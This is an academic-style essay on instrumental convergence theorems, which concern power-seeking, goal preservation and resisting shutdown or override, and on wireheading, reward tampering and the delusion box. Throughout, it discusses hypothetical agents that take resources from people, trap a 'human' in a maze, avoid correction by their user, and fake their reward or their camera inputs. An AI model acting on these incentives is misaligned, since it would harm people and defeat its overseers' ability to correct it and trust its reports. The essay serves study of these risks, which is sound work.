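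An older theorem is more relevant to taking things from others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divided the universe into regions and gave the agent a stock of resources to spend among them. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region. A *cheap lunch* is their term for a plan that may need some resources at first but returns them all and yields more. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make but later generate more than that.

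Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens to a certain meadow, and the meadow offers a "cheap lunch", which uses only resources the agent has to spare. If the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the meadow. The same is true of an agent that cares a little about the meadow, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds the difference in utility between the meadow's best and worst states. If that difference is 5 units, a gain of 8 is enough, but with a gain of 4 the theorem doesn't determine what the agent will do. Thorstad calls this trade-off rapid swamping, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares derive it without counting goals.

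An agent may destroy what is in a region even if it cares about that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagined a toy universe made of ones and zeros, with an agent that wants as many ones as possible, weighted by region. It can destroy a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. If there is enough left to improve elsewhere, the agent destroys all the digits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it does care about, it leaves at most one zero and either turns the other zeros into ones or destroys them for energy. Anyone living in either region who liked its original pattern would lose it.

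They draw the same conclusion about trade. An agent of this kind would trade with people only as long as trading gained it more than taking, so its good behaviour would depend on how strong people were. The mathematics is simple, as they say themselves, and the conclusion follows mostly from how they describe the agent. It maximises one fixed sum, extra resources never leave it worse off, and no law or scruple counts against taking them unless someone has written it into the utilities. The result gives no reason to think that a trained machine would fit this description.

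Simulations give some idea of how POWER changes when two agents share a world. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two agents with unrelated goals in a 31-cell maze. They trained one agent, representing a human, to act optimally in the maze on its own. Then they froze its behaviour and trained the second, representing a powerful AI, to act optimally around it. They calculated each agent's POWER for every arrangement of the two.

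Short-sighted agents had the most POWER at junctions, and far-sighted ones had the most near the centre of the maze. The "human" had less POWER when the "AI" was in one of these positions, but the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was. Although the two agents' goals were uncorrelated, arrangements that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. Over all the arrangements, the correlation between their POWER was −0.54 for short-sighted agents and −0.32 for far-sighted ones.

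Harris and Suo then barred the agents from occupying the same cell. For short-sighted agents the conflict became milder, with a correlation of −0.45, because both lost by standing next to each other. For far-sighted agents it became sharper, with the correlation going from −0.32 to −0.45. The AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared quite suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9.

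The maze shows that unrelated goals can be enough to bring agents into conflict, though the set-up made conflict more likely. Each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions, so either could lower the other's reward just by moving. The human also kept behaving as it had learned to when it was alone, and couldn't adapt to the AI or bargain with it. The calculations measure how much the AI could gain, averaged over many goals, from being able to block the corridor, but not how often an AI with a particular goal would block it.

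### Counting goals

Thorstad's second objection is that if the danger came from the number of options, it would be easy to remove. Suppose engineers replace the robot's cupboard with what he calls Dreamland, a network of states that the robot can move between freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has five states, the robot now has eight permanent outcomes to choose from, five in Dreamland and three beyond the hub. Each comes first in an eighth of the possible rankings, so a Dreamland outcome comes first in 25,200 rankings and one beyond the hub in 15,120. By the reasoning that made the robot avoid the cupboard, it should now choose Dreamland under most goals.

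Accepting this conclusion would make the problem of machines that resist shutdown absurdly easy to solve. One could instead reply that a clever robot would see little difference between the five ways of counting sheep and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply. If all five states always had the same reward, Dreamland would come first only a quarter of the time, as the cupboard did. But this reply requires asking which differences between states an agent would care about, rather than just counting the states. The same question then arises about the rooms beyond the hub, and about every state in which a real machine is still running.

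The theorems are true of Dreamland too, so it doesn't refute them, but it shows how far they are from Omohundro's original reasoning. His chess robot would play no more chess in Dreamland than if it were switched off, however many states Dreamland had. Shutdown is bad for such an agent because nothing it wants gets done afterwards, whereas the theorems rely on shutdown being a single state. The two reasons often coincide, since a machine that is still running can usually bring about a wide variety of things. When they lead to different conclusions, the informal argument seems the better guide.

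Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. The count could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with one of the reshuffled versions, but he doubts this. In his example, he is about to help an old lady across the street. He could also rob, blackmail or murder her, and he values the four outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those values to the outcomes, 18 make a crime the best option, the same proportion that sent the robot to the hub. But his upbringing and his capacity to learn made the other versions very unlikely, and adding more crimes to the list would not make those versions more likely. He thinks a superintelligent machine with reasonably good training could be just as reliable in preferring its own shutdown to the disempowerment of humanity.

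Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is the natural answer to this, since they count only goals that would survive training. But they then pick one of those goals at random, the step Thorstad questions. Their own illustration gives him some support. If training had filled in the unvisited states of *CoinRun* at random, the agent should have done something arbitrary when the coin moved. Instead it ran to the end of the level, as it always had. Its goal was wrong, but it was a simple extension of what the agent had learned. Whether the simple extensions of an advanced system's training would include resisting shutdown depends on that training, and can't be settled by counting the goals that fit it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues more generally that results resting on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to a claim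 about a wide range of both.

Turner has become more cautious. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. In the same year, he and Tadepalli warned in a footnote that a trained system may not be trying to maximise its reward. During training, the reward changes the network that chooses the actions, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will aim at reward in new situations. A theorem about agents that are optimal for a reward function might then be of little help in understanding an agent trained with that function. Turner has since come to regard optimal policies as misleading for thinking about AI alignment, and to regret how much his first paper relied on them. He still thinks the theorems are relevant to agents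 that make plans and choose among them according to their own goals.

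## What decision theory predicts for an agent with unknown goals

The theorems about POWER apply to an agent that collects rewards as it moves from state to state. Gallow and another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, ask what we could predict about an agent whose final goals could be anything. They use decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses given what it believes and wants. They draw the agent's utility function at random, give the agent a particular decision, and work out how likely each act is to have the highest expected utility.

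People reason similarly when they guess what a stranger will order for lunch. If a menu has four dishes and we know nothing about the stranger's tastes, each dish has a one-in-four chance. But if the fourth item is a buffet that includes the other three dishes and costs the same as any one of them, the buffet is the best guess, even if the stranger doesn't especially like buffets.

### Gallow's test

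Gallow counts an act as a convergent means if an agent choosing among *n* acts has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it. This test is easy to pass, and an act that passes could still be very unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because they favour round numbers, but hardly anyone will pick either.

No act is guaranteed to serve every possible goal. An agent that wants only to deliver milk quickly has no use for extra resources, and even keeping one's goals can be a mistake. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button will make it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button will make it want only to press the left. If the agent protects its goal by leaving the left button alone, it will never do what it wants. It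 does better to press the left button and lose the goal, then press the right button and get the goal back.

Gallow proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many utility functions favour each of them. But the instrumental convergence thesis is only about what is likely, so he also needs probabilities. He gets them from the orthogonality thesis. If an agent's intelligence gives no clue to its goals, someone who built an intelligent agent without designing its goals should not expect some goals more than others.

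In Gallow's model, a *world* is a complete way things might turn out, and the agent's utility function gives each world a score. He assumes that we expect the same score for every world, that a score is as likely to exceed this expected value by a given amount as to fall short by that amount, and that learning the scores of some worlds tells us nothing about the scores of the rest. A world includes everything the agent does, so the pi machine might care about more than its final number of digits. It might also strongly dislike pausing its calculations for long enough to seize somebody's computers.

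Under these assumptions, an agent making a one-off choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either. Every utility function has a mirror image, in which each score moves to the opposite side of the average, at the same distance from it. The mirror image is just as likely as the original and reverses the agent's preference.

### Leaving less to chance

With three acts, one can be more likely than the others to be the best, even though in any pair each is equally likely to be the better one. Suppose a guest whose tastes we don't know has to choose between a plate of one dish and two mixed plates, each with half portions of two other dishes. The single dish might be their favourite food or might disgust them. A mixed plate is more likely to fall somewhere in between, because a half they love will often come with a half they don't. So the single dish is the most likely of the three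 to be the guest's first choice, and also the most likely to be their last.

To calculate the size of this effect, Gallow adds the assumption that the scores of all worlds follow the same bell curve. The spread of an act's possible expected utilities is then proportional to

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent does A. An act with a certain result gets the maximum of 1, and a fair coin toss between two worlds gets about 0.71. In a choice between one certain act and two such coin tosses over different worlds, the agent picks the certain act about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent. So the bias is real but small. Gallow also proves a minimum that doesn't need the bell curve: an agent choosing among three acts has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing any one of them, and among four acts at least 12.5 per cent.

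### Keeping choices and keeping desires

The bias toward having more choices later can be much larger. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes, an agent that reaches the last one must take it. Each prize is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so on the first day the agent has a four-in-five chance of waiting.

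Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices. A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, as does an agent that can bind itself in advance. Here it has five plans: one is to take today's prize, and the other four begin with waiting. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will choose later and takes that as given, so it compares today's prize with the best of the others. Both kinds of agent will probably wait.

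Gallow derives the bias toward keeping one's desires in much the same way. Suppose an agent will have to choose between *a* and *b*, but can first accept a change to its desires that would make it choose *a*. It can end up with *a* and new desires if it accepts, or with either *a* or *b* and its old desires if it refuses. The agent judges these three endings by its current desires. If its scores for them follow the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent keeps its desires two times out of three. The argument allows for an agent that would like to be changed.

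Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, but an agent that drops a goal no longer has it. For example, a man who gives up wanting to be a pianist isn't irrational when he stops practising. This objection may not defeat Gallow's derivation, because his agent chooses while it still has the old desires, and by assumption it picks whatever those desires rank highest. But the objection does show that the derivation depends heavily on that assumption.

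### Survival, self-improvement and resources

Gallow finds no general bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list. An agent can't foresee everything a cleverer version of itself would do, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. Survival may also leave more to chance if the agent is so disruptive that the world would be more predictable without it. The biases don't clearly favour getting rid of people either. A plan to exterminate humanity would depend at many points on how people responded, and a world without them might present the agent with fewer decisions.

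He uses a game of Russian roulette to illustrate the difference between wanting choices and wanting to live. In each round, the agent can safely end the game or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent equally likely to choose any plan would probably pull it. The agent is biased toward acts that might lead to more choices, even when those acts might kill it before it can make them.

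The example depends on the game ending when the agent takes the safe option, which leaves a surviving agent with nothing more to decide. If surviving let the agent choose among a hundred careers, dying would remove that choice, and under the same model the safe option would usually be the rational one. Gallow concludes that for most items on Bostrom's list, there are *some* decisions in which a random agent is no more likely than not to pursue the item. He doesn't say how common such decisions are, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to decisions. An agent could therefore still favour survival in most of the decisions it actually faces.

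After Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* online in 2023, a reader argued that most random agents would improve their technology early on, because it would give them more control later. Gallow replied that the biases described in his draft could favor opposite choices. More plans may begin with improving technology, but their results are harder to predict, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger. He was sure only that a resolute agent is as likely to prefer one plan to another as the reverse. The reader answered that even odds between two whole plans don't imply even odds between their first steps. In the game with five prizes, any plan is as likely to beat any other as to lose to it, but four of the five begin with waiting. Similarly, nearly all the best plans might begin with improving technology.

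The reader then proposed a case in which neither bias applies. The world is fully predictable, and technology makes each change the agent can make ten times bigger without giving it more changes to choose from. Whether technology helps then depends on whether the scores of different worlds are independent, as Gallow assumes. If they are, technology doesn't help, because the agent can reach equally many worlds with or without it. But if the agent tends to value similar worlds similarly, it gains from being able to reach worlds that differ more. In the same way, a buyer is more likely to find a house they love by viewing ten houses in ten towns than ten on the same street.

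Other readers thought that real goals would violate independence, and this seems right. The pi machine, for example, would give almost the same score to two worlds that differed only in when a leaf fell in Peru. Gallow answered one critic by asking which probabilities they would use instead. That is a fair question, but the probabilities he chose may be a large part of why he found no bias toward technology or resources.

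### Tarsney's definitions

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney tries to identify what is true in the claim that agents seek power. His random agent also maximises expected utility, and it chooses at random between equally good options. He makes three assumptions about its utility function: swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a function more or less likely, no range of functions is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, but under the first assumption the agent is still no more likely to value two similar outcomes alike than two very different ones.

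Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, meaning ways of distributing probability over outcomes. He then asks how a random agent would choose between a position with more power and one with less. Power is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power as the one with less, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent is certain to. Each claim must hold for every probability distribution that meets his three assumptions.

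The simplest way to have more power is *inclusion*, where the stronger position offers every lottery that the weaker one does and at least one more. Suppose the robot in the corridor can enter the library and the kitchen, and a key would also let it into the greenhouse. If it likes the greenhouse best, it takes the key. Otherwise it is indifferent and takes the key half the time. All three rooms are equally likely to be its favourite, so overall it takes the key two times out of three. Inclusion is strictly convergent because the extra lottery can't make an agent worse off and some agents will want it.

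*Interiority* is more demanding, because it requires the stronger position to extend the range of lotteries in every direction. Suppose the robot has bad wheels, which take it to the room it heads for only half the time and otherwise to one of the three rooms at random. Better wheels would take it to the room it heads for 80 per cent of the time and otherwise to a random one. If it wants the kitchen, better wheels raise its chance of ending up there from 67 to 87 per cent, and likewise for the other rooms. Any agent that isn't indifferent among the rooms will choose the better wheels, so interiority is absolutely convergent.

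Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney also counts a position as more powerful if it would include the other's lotteries after some outcomes were swapped. He calls this *permuted inclusion*. A door to the kitchen and the greenhouse gives more power in this sense than a door to the library alone, and the robot chooses it two times out of three. But permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent in general, because the extra lottery may be useless to the agents who would need it.

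A random agent can be equally likely to choose either of two options even when one gives more power. Suppose door A gives an apple with probability 1/2, a pear with probability 1/3 and a plum with probability 1/6. Door B offers a choice between two lotteries. The first gives an apple with probability 1/3, a pear with 1/2 and a plum with 1/6, and the second gives an apple with 1/6, a pear with 2/3 and a plum with 1/6. Swapping apples and pears turns A's lottery into the first of B's, and B also offers a second, so B gives more power. But the chance of a plum is always the same, and both of B's lotteries give a lower chance of an apple and a higher chance of a pear than A's. Agents that prefer apples to pears therefore choose A and those with the opposite preference choose B, and a random agent is equally likely to be either. If the swapped copy of the smaller set of lotteries lies wholly in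 the interior of the larger set, the agent is again more likely than not to choose more power.

| How the stronger position compares with the weaker | What a random agent does | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | More likely to choose it | Strict |
| Interiority | Certain to choose it | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | At least as likely to choose it | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | More likely to choose it | Strict |

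Tarsney thinks inclusion covers survival and information, at least roughly. An agent that survives could still do nothing, just as it would if destroyed, and an agent with new information could ignore it and act as it would have anyway. General-purpose resources such as money come closer to interiority, though he admits this takes more idealisation.

### The price of power

Gallow had warned against making the thesis true by definition. If "power" means being able to pursue one's goals at no cost, then power is certainly useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results also tell us what an agent would give up for power. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of achieving whatever it wants, and a resource would raise that chance to 0.8. Success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. If trying to get the resource carries a probability *p* of immediate failure, the agent should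 try as long as

(1 − p) × 0.8 > 0.5

It will therefore accept any risk below 37.5 per cent, whether it wants digits of pi or world peace.

How much the agent will risk depends on its other prospects. An agent with a 0.75 chance of success should accept a risk of no more than 6.25 per cent to raise that chance to 0.8. If a failed attempt has a value of −1, which is worse than ordinary failure, the agent with a 0.5 chance should accept a risk of at most about 17 per cent. The calculation is the same for the pi machine as for an agent with good intentions, but people might make sure that a failed attempt was much worse for the machine than not trying.

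### Positions that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves that no single scale of power can rank all positions so that a random agent would usually choose the higher one. Some pairs of positions can't be ranked without knowing more about what the agent wants.

Suppose the army will send a recruit to one of ten bases, drawn from a hat. The recruit can either remove one base from the draw or add two extra tickets for one base. Removing a base leaves each of the others with a one-in-nine chance. Adding the tickets gives the chosen base a three-in-twelve chance and each of the others a one-in-twelve chance.

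A recruit who would be happy at every base but one should remove that base, which guarantees that they will be happy. Adding the extra tickets would leave a one-in-twelve chance of being sent there. A recruit who would be happy at only one base should add the tickets, which give a 25 per cent chance of going there, compared with 11 per cent if they removed another base. Tarsney's assumptions allow a random recruit to be much more likely to be the first kind than the second, or the reverse. So we can't say which option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict the recruit's choice.

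*Absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is an exception. Whatever the recruit wanted, being able to choose the base would be at least as good as either option. Nobody is likely to have absolute power over the world, but a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small change in expected utility, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of success should accept a risk of failure of almost 90 per cent to raise that chance to 99 per cent, but an agent that already has a 98 per cent chance should accept a risk of only about 1 per cent.

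Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining almost complete control. We may learn little from it about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and pursuing power can mean giving up a quiet private life. He also points out that one agent's power needn't reduce anyone else's. If a group of friends ordering pizza would all accept any topping that one of them suggested, each of them has absolute power over the order. People become rivals for power when they want different things and won't give way.

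### What remains in dispute

Gallow's bias toward having more choices is close to Tarsney's result for inclusion, although Gallow calls the thesis "mostly false" and Tarsney writes that it contains "a non-trivial grain of truth". In Gallow's model, the robot might like or dislike taking the key, so there are three worlds in which it has the key and two in which it doesn't. If each of the five is equally likely to be the best, the robot takes the key three times out of five, compared with two out of three in Tarsney's model.

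The difference between the models matters more for interiority. A robot that hated the better wheels might refuse them no matter how well they worked. Tarsney accepts that nothing would be absolutely convergent if agents could have such preferences. He expects weak and strict convergence to still hold, because an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it.

Gallow and Tarsney also use different standards for what would be worrying. Gallow asks whether catastrophe is the default outcome, and thinks we shouldn't consider a random agent more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival or gain it resources. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Both could be right, because even odds of catastrophe would not make it the default but would still be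 a serious risk.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to avoid assuming that goals are drawn at random. If a goal takes time to achieve and an agent regards it as settled, any chance that people will override the goal lowers how much of it the agent can expect to achieve. The agent therefore has an incentive to make an override less likely, however common or rare such goals are. But the argument doesn't show how strong this incentive is, and Clark concedes that it therefore gives "an incentive, not a prediction". It also excludes goals that an agent could achieve at once or by being switched off, which Gallow's random draw includes.

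In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad argues that survival, like robbing a bank, may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together. Gallow and Tarsney avoid the mistake of looking at one goal alone, because a utility function already weighs everything the agent wants. But the point does count against Tarsney's claim that a surviving agent could, by doing nothing, get the same results as a destroyed one, because a robot that stays on against its owner's wishes cannot also have obeyed them.

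In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne regard the matter as open and suggest making assumptions about an AI's circumstances instead of its goals. If people keep destroying AIs to replace them with better models, take the proceeds of the AIs' work and frustrate most of their goals, an AI's desire for survival or power is more likely to end in catastrophe. An AI with such poor prospects would also have less to lose by trying to gain power.

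None of these results settles how likely a real AI is to seek power, because developers don't draw its goals at random. A reader of Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary probabilities over goals are those produced by the training people actually use. Gallow calls for empirical work on what AI systems will want, and Tarsney allows that training might reliably produce agents with little interest in power.

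## Which agents would stimulate themselves

Omohundro's chess robot has to count the games it has won, and it stores the total in a memory register. Omohundro pointed out that its designers could give it either of two goals that sound almost the same. If its utility function ranks outcomes by the number in the register, the robot doesn't need to play chess. It can run a small program that keeps adding one to the register, which he compared to a rat hitting the lever or an alcoholic taking a drink. If the utility function ranks outcomes by the games the robot really wins, the robot gains no utility by adding to the register.

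Yampolskiy's survey of the problem, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, quotes Omohundro's account of how a robot that wanted real wins would reason. The robot would imagine itself running the new program, see that it would spend its time counting instead of playing, and conclude that it would win fewer games. It would then work hard to avoid the change.

Until a robot finds out that it can write to its own register, either goal leads it to play chess as well as it can. Its designers could watch thousands of games without learning which goal it had.

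### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agents would fool themselves if they could. They modelled their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learner, which no real computer could run. Such an agent considers every world that fits what it has seen so far and that a computer could simulate, then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

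Ring and Orseau placed a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's inputs. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box, and the program can rewrite whatever the world sends back. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Nothing in this set-up can damage or alter the agent, so the agent risks nothing by using the box.

Their reinforcement-learning agent, or reward agent, receives a reward between 0 and 1 with each input and wants as much as it can get over a fixed number of future steps. Because the reward is part of the input, the agent can have the box set it to 1 every time. Whether it does so depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Call that probability P, and let *r* be the average reward it would earn honestly in a world with a box. If it tries the box, it gets 1 when there is a box and at worst 0 when there isn't, so it can expect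 at least P. If it works honestly, it gets *r* when there is a box and at best 1 when there isn't, so it can expect at most P × r + (1 − P). It is therefore certain to prefer the box once

P > P × r + (1 − P)

Moving the terms with P to one side gives P × (2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that gets a reward of 0.5 without using the box will switch to the box by the time P passes 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An agent that gets 0.9 will switch by the time P passes 1/1.1, or about 0.91. These figures are upper limits because the calculation assumes the best case for not using the box, a perfect reward in a world where no box exists. If the agent instead got *r* in either world by not using the box, and nothing from a failed attempt to use it, it would switch as soon as P exceeded *r*. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become sufficiently sure that the box exists.

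The goal-seeking agent wants to reach a goal once, as soon as possible, but it judges success only by its inputs. Each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the goal is to reach the top of a mountain, which takes ten steps, and the box could show a convincing ascent in three. The climb is worth 1/1024, and trying the box is worth at least P × 1/8. The agent will prefer the box if P exceeds 1/128, less than 1 per cent.

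The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next input correctly. Inputs from the world are often hard to predict, whereas the box can send the same input forever. The agent also makes fewer wrong guesses in learning that the box exists than it would in learning everything about the world. So it discovers the box while the world is still hard to predict, and uses it to replace the world's inputs.

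The knowledge-seeking agent wants to know as much as possible by some distant date. It learns most from inputs it thought unlikely, because they rule out many of its theories about the world. If it used the box all the time, it would receive only what its own program produced and would learn nothing more about the world. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that the best possible agent of this kind will not use the box consistently. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because most of the arguments are not full proofs.

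Wanting knowledge can still lead an agent to waste its time. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built small working versions of such agents and put them in a grid of squares, one of which gave off random noise. Two agents that sought improbable inputs stopped exploring and watched the noise, but a third, which sought inputs that would change its beliefs, ignored it. In another demonstration, an agent that wanted reward was looking for a reward dispenser when it came within six steps of a square that would fix its reward at about ten quadrillion. It went straight to that square and no longer tried to do anything useful.

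Ring and Orseau compare their reward agent to a drug user, except that it can still see and think clearly. It needs to fake only its reward and can leave the rest of its input unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer observe the world. Observing the world accurately is of little use to an agent that nothing can harm, but when the reward agent can be harmed, it comes to behave like an agent that only wants to survive.

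### Altering the score and faking the evidence

A taxi driver whose meter charges by distance can cheat by rewiring it to charge more per kilometre, or by jacking up the car and letting the wheels spin. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for AI. An agent's reward function is usually a computer program that takes in information about the world and outputs a number. *Reward function tampering* means interfering with that program or with how people update it, and *input tampering* means interfering with the information the program receives.

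A bug in some versions of *Super Mario*, for example, lets a player run any code from inside the game by making a particular series of moves. A capable enough agent could use it to set its own score, which would be reward function tampering. A self-driving car would be tampering with its inputs if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appeared to have arrived, and then stopped driving.

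Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds. Two settings determine whether each diamond and each rock earns a point or loses one. The settings start out wrong, so rocks earn points and diamonds don't. If the agent walks over the user's square, the settings change to the right values. The agent can also flip either setting by standing on it. An ordinary reward agent makes both rocks and diamonds earn points, then pushes both into the goal area.

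Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in which the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by switching to a more generous one. But such an agent may foresee that if the user corrects its reward function, its later self will collect diamonds instead of rocks. That outcome is bad by its current function, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The problem is again Omohundro's drive to preserve goals. Everitt and colleagues avoid it with an agent that plans as if its later self would keep the current function whatever happened. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or tamper with the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

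This remedy does not prevent input tampering. In another version of the grid, the agent can see only four squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds it sees in the goal area. The agent can stick pictures of diamonds over its camera lens and walk to the goal area, where it sees four of them. Its reward function hasn't changed, and the reward for this view is at or near the maximum.

Everitt and colleagues suggest basing reward on the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. An agent that has stuck pictures of diamonds on its own lens can know they are pictures, so it won't believe it is looking at diamonds. But the reward function has to read these beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent stores 90 per cent confidence in one state of the world over another as (0.9, 0.1), but after an update stores the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage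 the opposite behaviour. The agent's inputs must also at least sometimes show how the task is going, or the agent will have no accurate beliefs to reward.

### Goals about the world

The idea of basing rewards on beliefs comes from Hibbard (2011). *Model-based Utility Functions* proposed that an agent should first work out from its experience what the world is like, and then calculate utility from this model. Hibbard's concern for his own dogs worked that way. He couldn't see them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen because he couldn't hear them, and he judged that they were reasonably happy. If he watched a film, he would see and hear things that weren't happening, but he wouldn't revise his opinion of the dogs because he would know the film was make-believe.

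He showed with two examples how such an agent could avoid deluding itself. One amounts to betting on a light. Every fourth second the light comes on or goes off at random, and otherwise it stays as it is. Each second the agent bets on whether the light will be on in the next, and its utility is 1 if the real light matches the bet and 0 if it doesn't. It sees the light through an input that it can overwrite. If it leaves the input alone, it is sure to win three bets out of four and has an even chance of winning the other, so its utility averages 0.875. If it always overwrites the input, it can't tell whether the light is on, and its utility averages 0.5. An agent whose utility depended on what it saw rather than on the real light would overwrite the input to match its bets and score 1 every time.

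Hibbard admitted that two examples don't prove anything about agents in general. The agent in this example protects its view of the light because it needs the information. In a fully predictable world, it would need no more observations once it had learned how the world works, so faking its inputs would neither help nor hurt it.

Before such an agent has learned its model, its designers also have to specify what it should care about. They might write "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". This works only if the agent can recognise John Smith and his health in the model it learns. If it can't, it may fail or keep searching for a match.

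Hibbard proved that an agent that cares about the world won't change its utility function into one that favours self-delusion, provided that it makes only changes its current utility function counts as strict improvements, and that nothing in its environment can read or alter its program. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard used the same argument to explain why he didn't become a methamphetamine addict. He valued his health and his wife, and could foresee that addiction would stop him valuing them. The argument assumes that the agent's model of the world is accurate, but Hibbard noted that an inaccurate model causes simpler disasters than wireheading, such as shooting oneself after mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

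Tomasik (2014) suggested in an essay that an agent's willingness to wirehead depends mainly on whether it judges an action by the utility function it has before the action or the one it has afterwards. Suppose an agent could rewrite its code to always report the highest possible reward. If it judges the rewrite by the function it will have afterwards, it can write one that gives the rewrite the highest possible rating. An agent that uses its current function would refuse, because it sees that it would stop doing anything about the world.

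This explains why the robot that wants real wins leaves its register alone, but not why the other robot tampers. The other robot wants a high number in its register, so it can judge by its present utility function and still approve of adding to the number. The wireheading agent in Tomasik's example reasons the same way. Its goal is to maximise the reported reward, and faking the report is the quickest way to do that. Judging by the present function protects whatever goal an agent has, so it prevents wireheading only if the goal is about something other than the signal. Tomasik called his argument speculative and said he had heard of AIs that did wirehead themselves.

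### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick posed a similar choice for humans in *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a machine that could make you think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You could choose a lifetime of experiences in advance. Nozick thought that we wouldn't plug in, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, draw a parallel with machines, in which a reward agent would plug in but an agent with a utility function about the state of the world would not.

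In Tomasik's version, the machine would also make you believe that your family and everyone else were perfectly happy. He imagines a parent whose utility is her own happiness plus half the happiness of each of her two children. Suppose all three are at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, so her utility is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. In the machine she would be at 10, but without her the children would fall to 1, so her utility would be 10 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11, and she should stay out. Once inside, she would believe that all three were at 10 and would put her utility at 20, but she chooses using the beliefs she has beforehand.

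If the children had devoted grandparents and would fall only to 4, the total with the machine would be 10 + 2 + 2 = 14, and she should plug in. So an agent that cares about the world will refuse only if it cares more about what it would lose there than about what the machine offers.

Philosophers have become less sure what people's refusals to enter the experience machine show, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, attributed the refusals to status quo bias, a preference for whatever one already has, and denied that they are evidence that people value contact with reality. Someone who wouldn't give up their present life for the machine might be just as unwilling to leave the machine if they learned they had always been in it. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists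 other influences that critics have blamed, including doubts about whether the machine would work, horror at Nozick's description of it, and the difficulty of giving up responsibility for loved ones. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, argued that other critics' replacement scenarios were also biased, and ran experiments to find a better one.

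These criticisms are mainly about whether Nozick refuted the view that only experience makes a life go well. Responsibility for loved ones still matters for predicting what an agent will do. A father who stays out of the machine because his daughter needs him is acting on a goal about the world. But if most refusals come from status quo bias, Nozick's example is weaker evidence than it seems that people have strong goals of this kind.

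### Mistakes and loopholes

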